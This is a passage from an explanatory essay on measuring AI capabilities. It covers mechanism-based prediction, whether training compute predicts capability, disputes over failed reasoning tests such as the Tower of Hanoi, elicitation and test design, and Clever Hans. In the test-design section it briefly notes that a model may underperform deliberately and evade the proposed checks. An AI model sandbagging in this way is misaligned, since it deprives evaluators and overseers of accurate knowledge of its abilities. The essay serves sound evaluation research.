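Researchers can avoid much of that mismatch with an interchange intervention, which swaps internal activity between two runs of the same model. Suppose a model must output "yes" if an item's price lies within a given range and "no" otherwise. It might check the lower and upper limits separately and output "yes" only if the price passes both checks. For a price of $7 and a range of $5 to $10, the output should be "yes". If the range is $8 to $10, the price fails the lower-limit check, so the output should be "no".

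Suppose researchers think they have found where the model stores the result of the lower-limit check. They copy the activity there from the second run into the first and change nothing else. If they are right, the answer to the first question should change from "yes" to "no". They repeat this with many pairs of questions and count how often the model gives the predicted answer. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the stored result affects the output.

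Huang and colleagues used mechanisms identified in this way to predict which of a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs would be right. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol or the wording of the question. For each new question, they took the activity that carried the key intermediate result and inserted it into questions the model had already answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the mechanism implied, the model was probably using its usual method on the new question, so its answer was probably right.

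Each prediction method's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On price questions in the familiar format, an ordinary probe scored 0.955 and the check based on the mechanism scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, but the check's fell only to 0.856. The probe had probably relied on patterns that accompanied right answers in the familiar format but did not help produce them.

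In another task, the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. When the researchers used names from a different language, its accuracy dropped from 98% to 83%. The mechanism check separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. Overall, the check was the best predictor in eight of the ten altered settings.

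This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour beyond the original test. But the method needs a good account of the mechanism, and researchers have one only for some narrow tasks. On familiar questions from MMLU, which covers many unrelated subjects, the check scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. The method also predicts whether particular answers are right on tasks the model can already do fairly well, and does not discover abilities that nobody has tested.

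### Counting circuits and the microprocessor experiment

Critics can object that research on mechanisms just counts smaller parts. Instead of layers or parameters, a researcher might list a model's features, which are patterns of activity that represent something such as a colour, or its circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a step. Inferring that a model can judge distance because it has a feature for distance has the same weakness as inferring colour vision from receptors. The models Fu and colleagues studied contained readable information about distance but judged distance far less accurately than their encoders allowed.

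The objection is sound against anyone who infers an ability from a list of features, because even a long list doesn't predict how changing one intermediate result would change the output. Defenders of the view can reply that their claim is about how the parts interact. Similarly, opponent wiring in mantis shrimps, if they have it, would matter because of how it compares receptors. An interchange intervention can test a claim about interaction by changing an intermediate result and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

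An experiment on a computer chip raises a harder problem for this view. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of each one at every moment. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

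Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Those transistors help carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods found real patterns in the data, but they did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

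Researchers who study neural networks can't answer this by pointing to their complete access to the network, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip. They can reply that the experiment shows the weakness of particular methods, since electrical engineers understand the same chip very well. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, illustrates the difference in methods with the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's story about how to understand a radio. An engineer traces the radio's components and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist cuts a transistor out of each of a hundred radios and notes the strange noises they make.

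Jonas and Kording write that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Shrestha and colleagues' one-token arithmetic questions come closer to that. Still, a layer is not an "arithmetic layer" just because removing it breaks arithmetic, just as a transistor that Donkey Kong needs is not a "Donkey Kong transistor". Interchange interventions go further because researchers have to state in advance what a component computes and can then find out that they were wrong.

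Jonas and Kording could only tell that their methods had failed because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how a trained language model works. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism only by intervening on the model or giving it new inputs and checking whether it behaves as predicted, so a claim about mechanism still depends on behavioural evidence.

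## Does the link between compute and capability survive a change of design?

Compute predicts average benchmark scores well when a developer changes only a model's scale. It is much less useful if the same compute produces different capabilities in models that come from different companies or years, or use different training methods.

### Capability per parameter

Parameter counts go out of date especially fast. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University proposed the Densing Law, which concerns a model's capability density:

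density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark scores. Its density is that count divided by its actual number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open models has doubled about every 3.5 months, which is an increase of about 11-fold a year. On that trend, a model with 6.5 billion parameters can match the best 70-billion-parameter model of a year earlier.

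The trend holds for benchmark averages, but Bojie Li found that it does not hold for stored facts. A small new model can therefore match a large old one at reasoning and still store far fewer facts.

Density can also rise without better methods, because developers now train small models for longer. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as one with about 20 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. The smaller model's density would be nearly three times that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but training it would take 14 times the compute.

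The figures for a small model may omit some of the compute behind it. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training makes it look more efficient than it is, because its performance depends partly on the teacher.

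### How much further compute goes each year

Researchers define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It is hard to measure because newer models usually have more compute and better methods. If we plot capability against compute for models from different years, the slope therefore includes the effect of better methods as well as the effect of compute.

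In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Epoch AI separated the two with the formula

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability on the scale behind the Epoch index, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. F is the model's training compute. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods.

To estimate k, the researchers compared models within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because Meta had trained each family with one recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. They subtracted k ln F from the scores of other models to get b, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. That rise has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold each year.

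The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. By this estimate, 0.25 units came from compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the other 0.30, slightly more than half, came from better methods. Someone who credited compute with all 0.55 units would think it more than twice as effective as it was within the Llama families.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families give central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The 20-fold estimate comes from Llama 3.1, for which extra compute seemed to help unusually little. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

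If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, these rates imply the following requirements in later years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

A fixed figure such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year. Adjusting the figure for the date helps, but after three years the highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of 125.

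Much of the progress seems to come from training data, which a compute figure does not describe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

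If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. This may be lower than Epoch AI's estimate because the experiments left out reasoning training and unpublished methods. Their size could also contribute, since they used a millionth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model and some methods help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. For such a method, no single yearly rate applies to models of every size. Epoch AI's formula assumes that one does, because the researchers had too little data to test that assumption.

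### Reasoning training and inference compute

The usual estimate of training compute adds the operations for pretraining to those for later training, as if each operation contributed equally. That assumption mattered little while pretraining took 90 to 99% of the total, but it matters much more for reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing.

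Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. Accuracy was 48% for GPT-4o and 77% for o1-high on GPQA Diamond, and 50% and 95% on the hardest level of MATH. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On the earlier trend, GPQA Diamond accuracy rose 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so 10% more compute should have added half a point, and a 29-point gain should have required about 260 times the compute.

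OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related or how much compute it used. R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a similar case. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model.

Reasoning training also increases the computation a model uses to answer. A model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 10¹³ operations to write a 500-token answer and about 10¹⁵ to generate 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Neither amount is part of the model's training compute. Some of o1-high's advantage came from this longer reasoning, so the comparison with GPT-4o does not show what the extra training achieved on its own.

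Even the total for training compute depends on what is included. Developers use other models to write training text and to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Synthetic text from GPT-4o accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order did not, so two regulators could have assigned the same model different totals.

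Such large gains from a small share of compute may not continue. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate it would soon match the compute used for pretraining. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's figures from November 2026 did not yet show a slowdown.

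### Whether capabilities sped up

If reasoning training changed the relation between compute and capability, progress should have sped up when developers adopted it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speed-up in four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months.

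The Epoch index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is unclear.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. The measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model automatically. The difference suggests that the new training improved some abilities much more than others. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning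 models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

These trends are measured over time, so they could reflect faster growth in compute as well as better methods. *METR Time Horizons* argues against faster compute growth as the explanation, citing earlier research in which time horizons and training compute both grew roughly three- to fourfold a year. After 2024, time horizons grew about tenfold a year, although companies were not increasing compute any faster than before. If that is right, a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low by a factor that grew each year.

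### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because measuring it doesn't require counting compute. The record Pachocki published covers 13 OpenAI models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore improved from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

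Loss was a poor guide to capability for most of the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to later training and reasoning. In the last eight months of that period, OpenAI's best score on the Epoch index rose from 147 for o3 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI.

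Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total is still 900 but the average rises to 1.00. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o. Unless the published figures correct for this, they make later models look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. OpenAI also acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

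Cotra and Denain estimated the sevenfold acceleration in 2026 by fitting two straight lines to the record, with a break in February. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it. The ratio between these rates varies from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

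More compute could explain much of this. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research and unused computing capacity all at once. If the exponent of 0.050 from the first scaling laws held, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with no change of method would take about 37 times the compute. That exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale, but it shows that loss can fall sharply without a change in the link between compute and loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute in place of release dates.

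Techkoll reports that the Epoch index and METR's capability index show no matching break in 2026. In a note from 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. If so, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in that ability while their loss was almost flat, then mainly in prediction after February 2026, and their combined capability could have risen fairly steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and so far it rests mostly on one company's record. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, shows a less distinct acceleration on a different set of text.

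### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

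Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, both report that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Compute could still have contributed as much as before if it kept growing at its old rate, with better methods providing the extra progress.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help most in separating the effects of compute from those of methods.

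A competing explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this is right, each company sped up once, when it changed its training. Which explanation is correct matters for forecasts of AI research, but under either one, a change in methods altered how much capability Anthropic got from its compute.

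### What compute can still predict

Compute still helps distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. On Epoch AI's average slope, a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.77 capability units, about as much as better methods add in 2.6 years. Among models released in the same year, one with a hundred times more compute will usually be better overall. A twofold difference corresponds to only 0.12 units, which better methods add in less than five months, so compute can't reliably rank two leading models.

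Better methods may also depend on compute. Researchers need it to run experiments, distillation requires a large teacher, and some techniques work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might slow considerably if companies could no longer scale up training, although METR foresaw no such bottleneck. If he is right, some of the progress that Epoch AI's formula attributes to methods is due to compute. This would support a link between a company's total compute and its progress. Predictions from the compute of a single training run would still be unreliable, since another company could use the first company's methods or distil its model.

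Independent researchers cannot properly test the link between compute and capability on leading models, because most developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI had enough data to calculate slopes within a model family only for Llama models that are now several generations old. For other models, researchers often have to estimate compute. A bad estimate can make the trend appear to fail, and an estimate that assumed the trend can make it appear to hold.

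A decisive experiment would take training recipes from several years and train models with each at several levels of compute, up to the largest affordable. The developer would test every model before and after reasoning training, with the same limits on output tokens and tools, and report the compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teachers separately. If capability rose with compute at the same slope for every recipe, compute plus a correction for the recipe would be enough to predict a new model's average score. If the slopes differed, the correction would change with scale, and a recipe that did better in small models could do worse in large ones. Patel and Han have done a small version of this for pretraining. Data are still missing for models a million times larger and for reasoning training, and only the leading companies are likely to have them.

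## What a failed test shows

A subject can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because something else about the test makes it fail. For example, some dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward. In the standard task, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see into, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that has kept track of the reward should search the new place. But Voudouris and colleagues explain that the dogs had been tracking the container instead, so their failures were poor evidence that they lacked the ability.

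Language models have made arithmetic errors for a similarly incidental reason. A tokeniser that cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. To add the two numbers, the model has to match digits at different positions in different tokens. If the tokeniser starts from the right, it produces 1, 234 and 567, and 89 and 012, which line up as they would on paper. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that splitting numbers from the right made models much better at arithmetic. Someone who had seen only the errors made with left-to-right splitting could have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't add.

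### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges AI researchers to adopt the distinction. Limited memory can make a native English speaker lose the thread of a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, even though they know the grammar. Similarly, babies may drop their toys simply because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at an object resting on a surface.

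Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is absent. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar that lets signers build complex sentences. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the limits of his vocal tract can't explain it.

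Competence in this sense is not quite the same as capability, since a language model can hold information about the right answer and still not state it. But a failed test of either leaves open whether the subject would succeed under different conditions. Those conditions include how the subject has been living, as with the laboratory mantis shrimps that stopped telling colours from grey after ten weeks.

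### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In the much-discussed paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed that reasoning models lack a general ability. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move without tools, in up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked their answers. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

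Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rate fell to zero with a few more. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. They did even worse on River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

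Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the results in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) as evidence that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

Critics soon found faults in the tests. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the Apple team had used River Crossing puzzles that have no solution (six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people) and counted each one as a failure. He also calculated that a Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). When he asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though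 he ran only a few trials.

The output limit can't explain failures with eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit and suggested they were cutting long answers short. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a blog post from the same month, gives direct evidence of this for larger puzzles. When its author repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through it. This could account for both the zero scores and the shorter reasoning at those sizes.

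The Apple team revised the paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also showed that with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40, long before their answers approached any length limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' arguments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. It did well on River Crossing once they left out the impossible puzzles. It solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, although it had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few valid solutions.

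Several leading models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out a Hanoi solution for eight or more disks, even when the answer fitted easily within the limit. That finding held up, but the results for River Crossing with six or more pairs were no evidence that the models could not solve the puzzle. Whether the broader conclusion about reasoning holds depends on why the models failed at Hanoi.

### Small errors in long tasks

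A long solution can fail even if the model is good at choosing moves. Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right, its errors are independent, and one wrong move ruins the solution. It solves five disks, which take 31 moves, 73% of the time (0.99³¹), eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks 0.003% of the time. On a graph of success against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's skill at choosing a move stays the same. Asking for a few moves at a time, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because the model still needs 255 correct moves for eight disks.

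The Apple team tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a longer answer is more likely to contain an error introduced by chance. When the team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed. That rules out random choice as the main cause, but the most probable token can still be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the network gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, causing small errors that build up. They gave models a simple rule for every Hanoi move and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, and closely followed a curve they had derived by assuming that errors accumulate. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it might also fit a gradual decline with another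 cause, but the same formula fitted most of the other tasks they tried, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers.

If failures come from carrying out a plan rather than finding one, models should also fail at long tasks that need no planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first step still made mistakes later. The best model, GPT-5, managed more than 2,100 steps in one answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. In such tasks, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete many more steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

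*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, using a single answer for each move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Voting would reduce the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion if the errors were independent. They were not fully independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no mistakes.

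This is strong evidence that accumulated errors, rather than the difficulty of any single move, stopped models from finishing long Hanoi solutions. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have devised the strategy, because the researchers supplied it. The successful system was also much more elaborate than what the Apple team had tested, which was one model writing one answer.

Newer models still failed some puzzles without tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did best on logic problems, where it passed all six levels. Failure on one kind of puzzle is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on others.

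### How much the settings matter

Elicitation means bringing out the best performance a system can give, for example with better prompts, tools, more reasoning, repeated attempts or further training. Recent experiments show that its effects range from modest to enormous:

| What changed | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a tool for running code | GPT-5.6 Sol, deepest circuit problems | 1 of 100 correct | 44 of 50 correct |
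| Raised reasoning effort from low to default | GPT-5.5, puzzles written by other models | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Allowed random choice of tokens | DeepSeek-R1, Hanoi with eight disks | about 0% | 18.2% |
| Added reasoning training and written reasoning | DeepSeek-V3, then R1, running totals | fewer than 4 steps | over 100 steps |

The first row comes from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which used problems built from logic circuits of adjustable depth. The figure of 44 out of 50 counts unfinished runs as failures. The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which solved none of 100 problems at the greatest depth without tools. Both models were already using high reasoning effort, so a tester who varied only the amount of reasoning would have missed the largest effect.

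The comparison of reasoning effort comes from *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another. The puzzles were not identical at the two settings, so the 8-point gap is approximate. More effort can also make results worse. On the easiest Apple puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat reasoning models, because the reasoning models often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

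A better prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, although Pro was stronger on the paper's other tasks. If a tester tunes the prompt for only one model, the comparison partly measures the tester's prompt writing.

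Repeated attempts help when there is a way to recognise a correct answer. At the 18.2% success rate in the table, ten independent attempts would include at least one correct solution 87% of the time. A simple program can check Hanoi solutions, but without a checker, a user would have ten answers and no easy way to choose between them.

Further training is the hardest kind of elicitation to interpret because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. If a model's score jumps after a few examples teach it the required answer format, it could probably do the task already. But if it needs a million worked solutions to improve, it may have been unable to do the task before that training. The change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is hard to classify because R1 had extra training and could also write out its reasoning, which V3 could not do in that test.

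### Designing a test whose failures mean something

A tester should first check that the task has a solution, which the larger River Crossing puzzles did not. The next step is to include an easy version that the system should pass if it understands the rules and the answer format. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten of the shallowest circuit problems without tools, so its failures on the deepest ones probably came from the depth. Opus 4.8 solved only six of the ten, so its failures on deeper problems are harder to attribute to depth alone.

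Utsho and colleagues also included an easy level to check whether models could follow the rules and formatting, but only two of the six models passed it on Sudoku. The models had to give the finished grid as a string of 81 characters. The four that failed may have been bad at Sudoku or bad at writing grids that way, and we can't tell which from their failures at harder levels.

Testing the same ability in several formats can separate such explanations. For the Tower of Hanoi, asking for a few moves at a time avoids the output limit, supplying the algorithm means the model doesn't have to find a strategy, and asking for a program means it doesn't have to carry out every step. Testers should also record refusals and abandoned answers separately from wrong ones. If a model fails in every format, the evidence that it lacks the ability is much stronger, as it was with Nim. A model may also underperform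 deliberately, and these changes might not reveal that.

Testers should report how hard they tried, including the prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts, and put similar effort into each model they compare. The number of attempts matters even when none succeeds. If a model fails all 25 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10 attempts, the number Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used, it could be as high as 26%.

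Plotting success against effort shows whether the tester stopped too soon. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems with one attempt each, 9% with ten and 25% with a hundred. Its score is still rising, so the result at a hundred attempts reflects the budget more than the model's limit. A curve that stays at zero is better evidence of inability. The Apple team found such a curve on their hardest puzzles, where neither reasoning models nor ordinary ones improved with a larger token budget. Even that result showed only that more tokens of the same kind didn't help. The models might still have improved with a tool for running code.

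The conclusion should name those conditions. "Reasoning models cannot reason" goes far beyond a result such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not write out a correct ten-disk solution in 25 attempts, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens." Other researchers can check the narrower claim, and later results can't easily overturn it.

### When to stop trying

One objection to this standard is that it makes it impossible to show that an ability is absent. Whatever a tester has tried, someone can suggest another prompt, a better tool or an extra month of training. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability has the same difficulty. Mathematical proofs could avoid this difficulty, but they settle few practical questions about AI models.

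A workable answer is to limit the effort to what the system's users could realistically apply. The claim is then that nobody with those resources is likely to get the system to do the task. A tester can check this by applying that much effort and seeing whether performance has levelled off. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* asks why anyone should judge a model without tools when ordinary chatbots can already run code. There is no good reason to leave that tool out when the claim is about what users can do with a chatbot.

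Shojaee and colleagues defend testing the model without software by saying that they wanted to study its own reasoning. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answers. This restriction is reasonable if the conclusion is about working by hand, but the result can't support a claim about what the model can do with software.

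The right limit also depends on the users. The million-move Hanoi solution took more than three million calls to the model, which a company could afford but a casual user probably would not attempt. If a developer releases a model's parameters, users can train it further, so a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability should include such training. A developer that offers the model only through its own website can leave out training that the website doesn't allow, as long as it repeats the test when it adds new tools.

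## What a passed test shows

A subject can pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is the standard example. The experiments that explained his success are still a good model for checking other apparent successes.

### Clever Hans

The horse Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and appeared to read, count, add, name the weekday of a date and recognise musical notes. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes tests from 1904 that compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with his answers when nobody present did.

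In the reading test, only the horse, Hans, could see the number on the card. In the addition test, his owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each sum with both men knowing the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
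| Find a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst also tried to explain the few correct answers in the last column. Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question, so a correct 3 was weak evidence that he knew the answer. In a separate test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was nearby and knew those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper didn't know.

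Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders to find out how the horse was getting the answers. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the failures.

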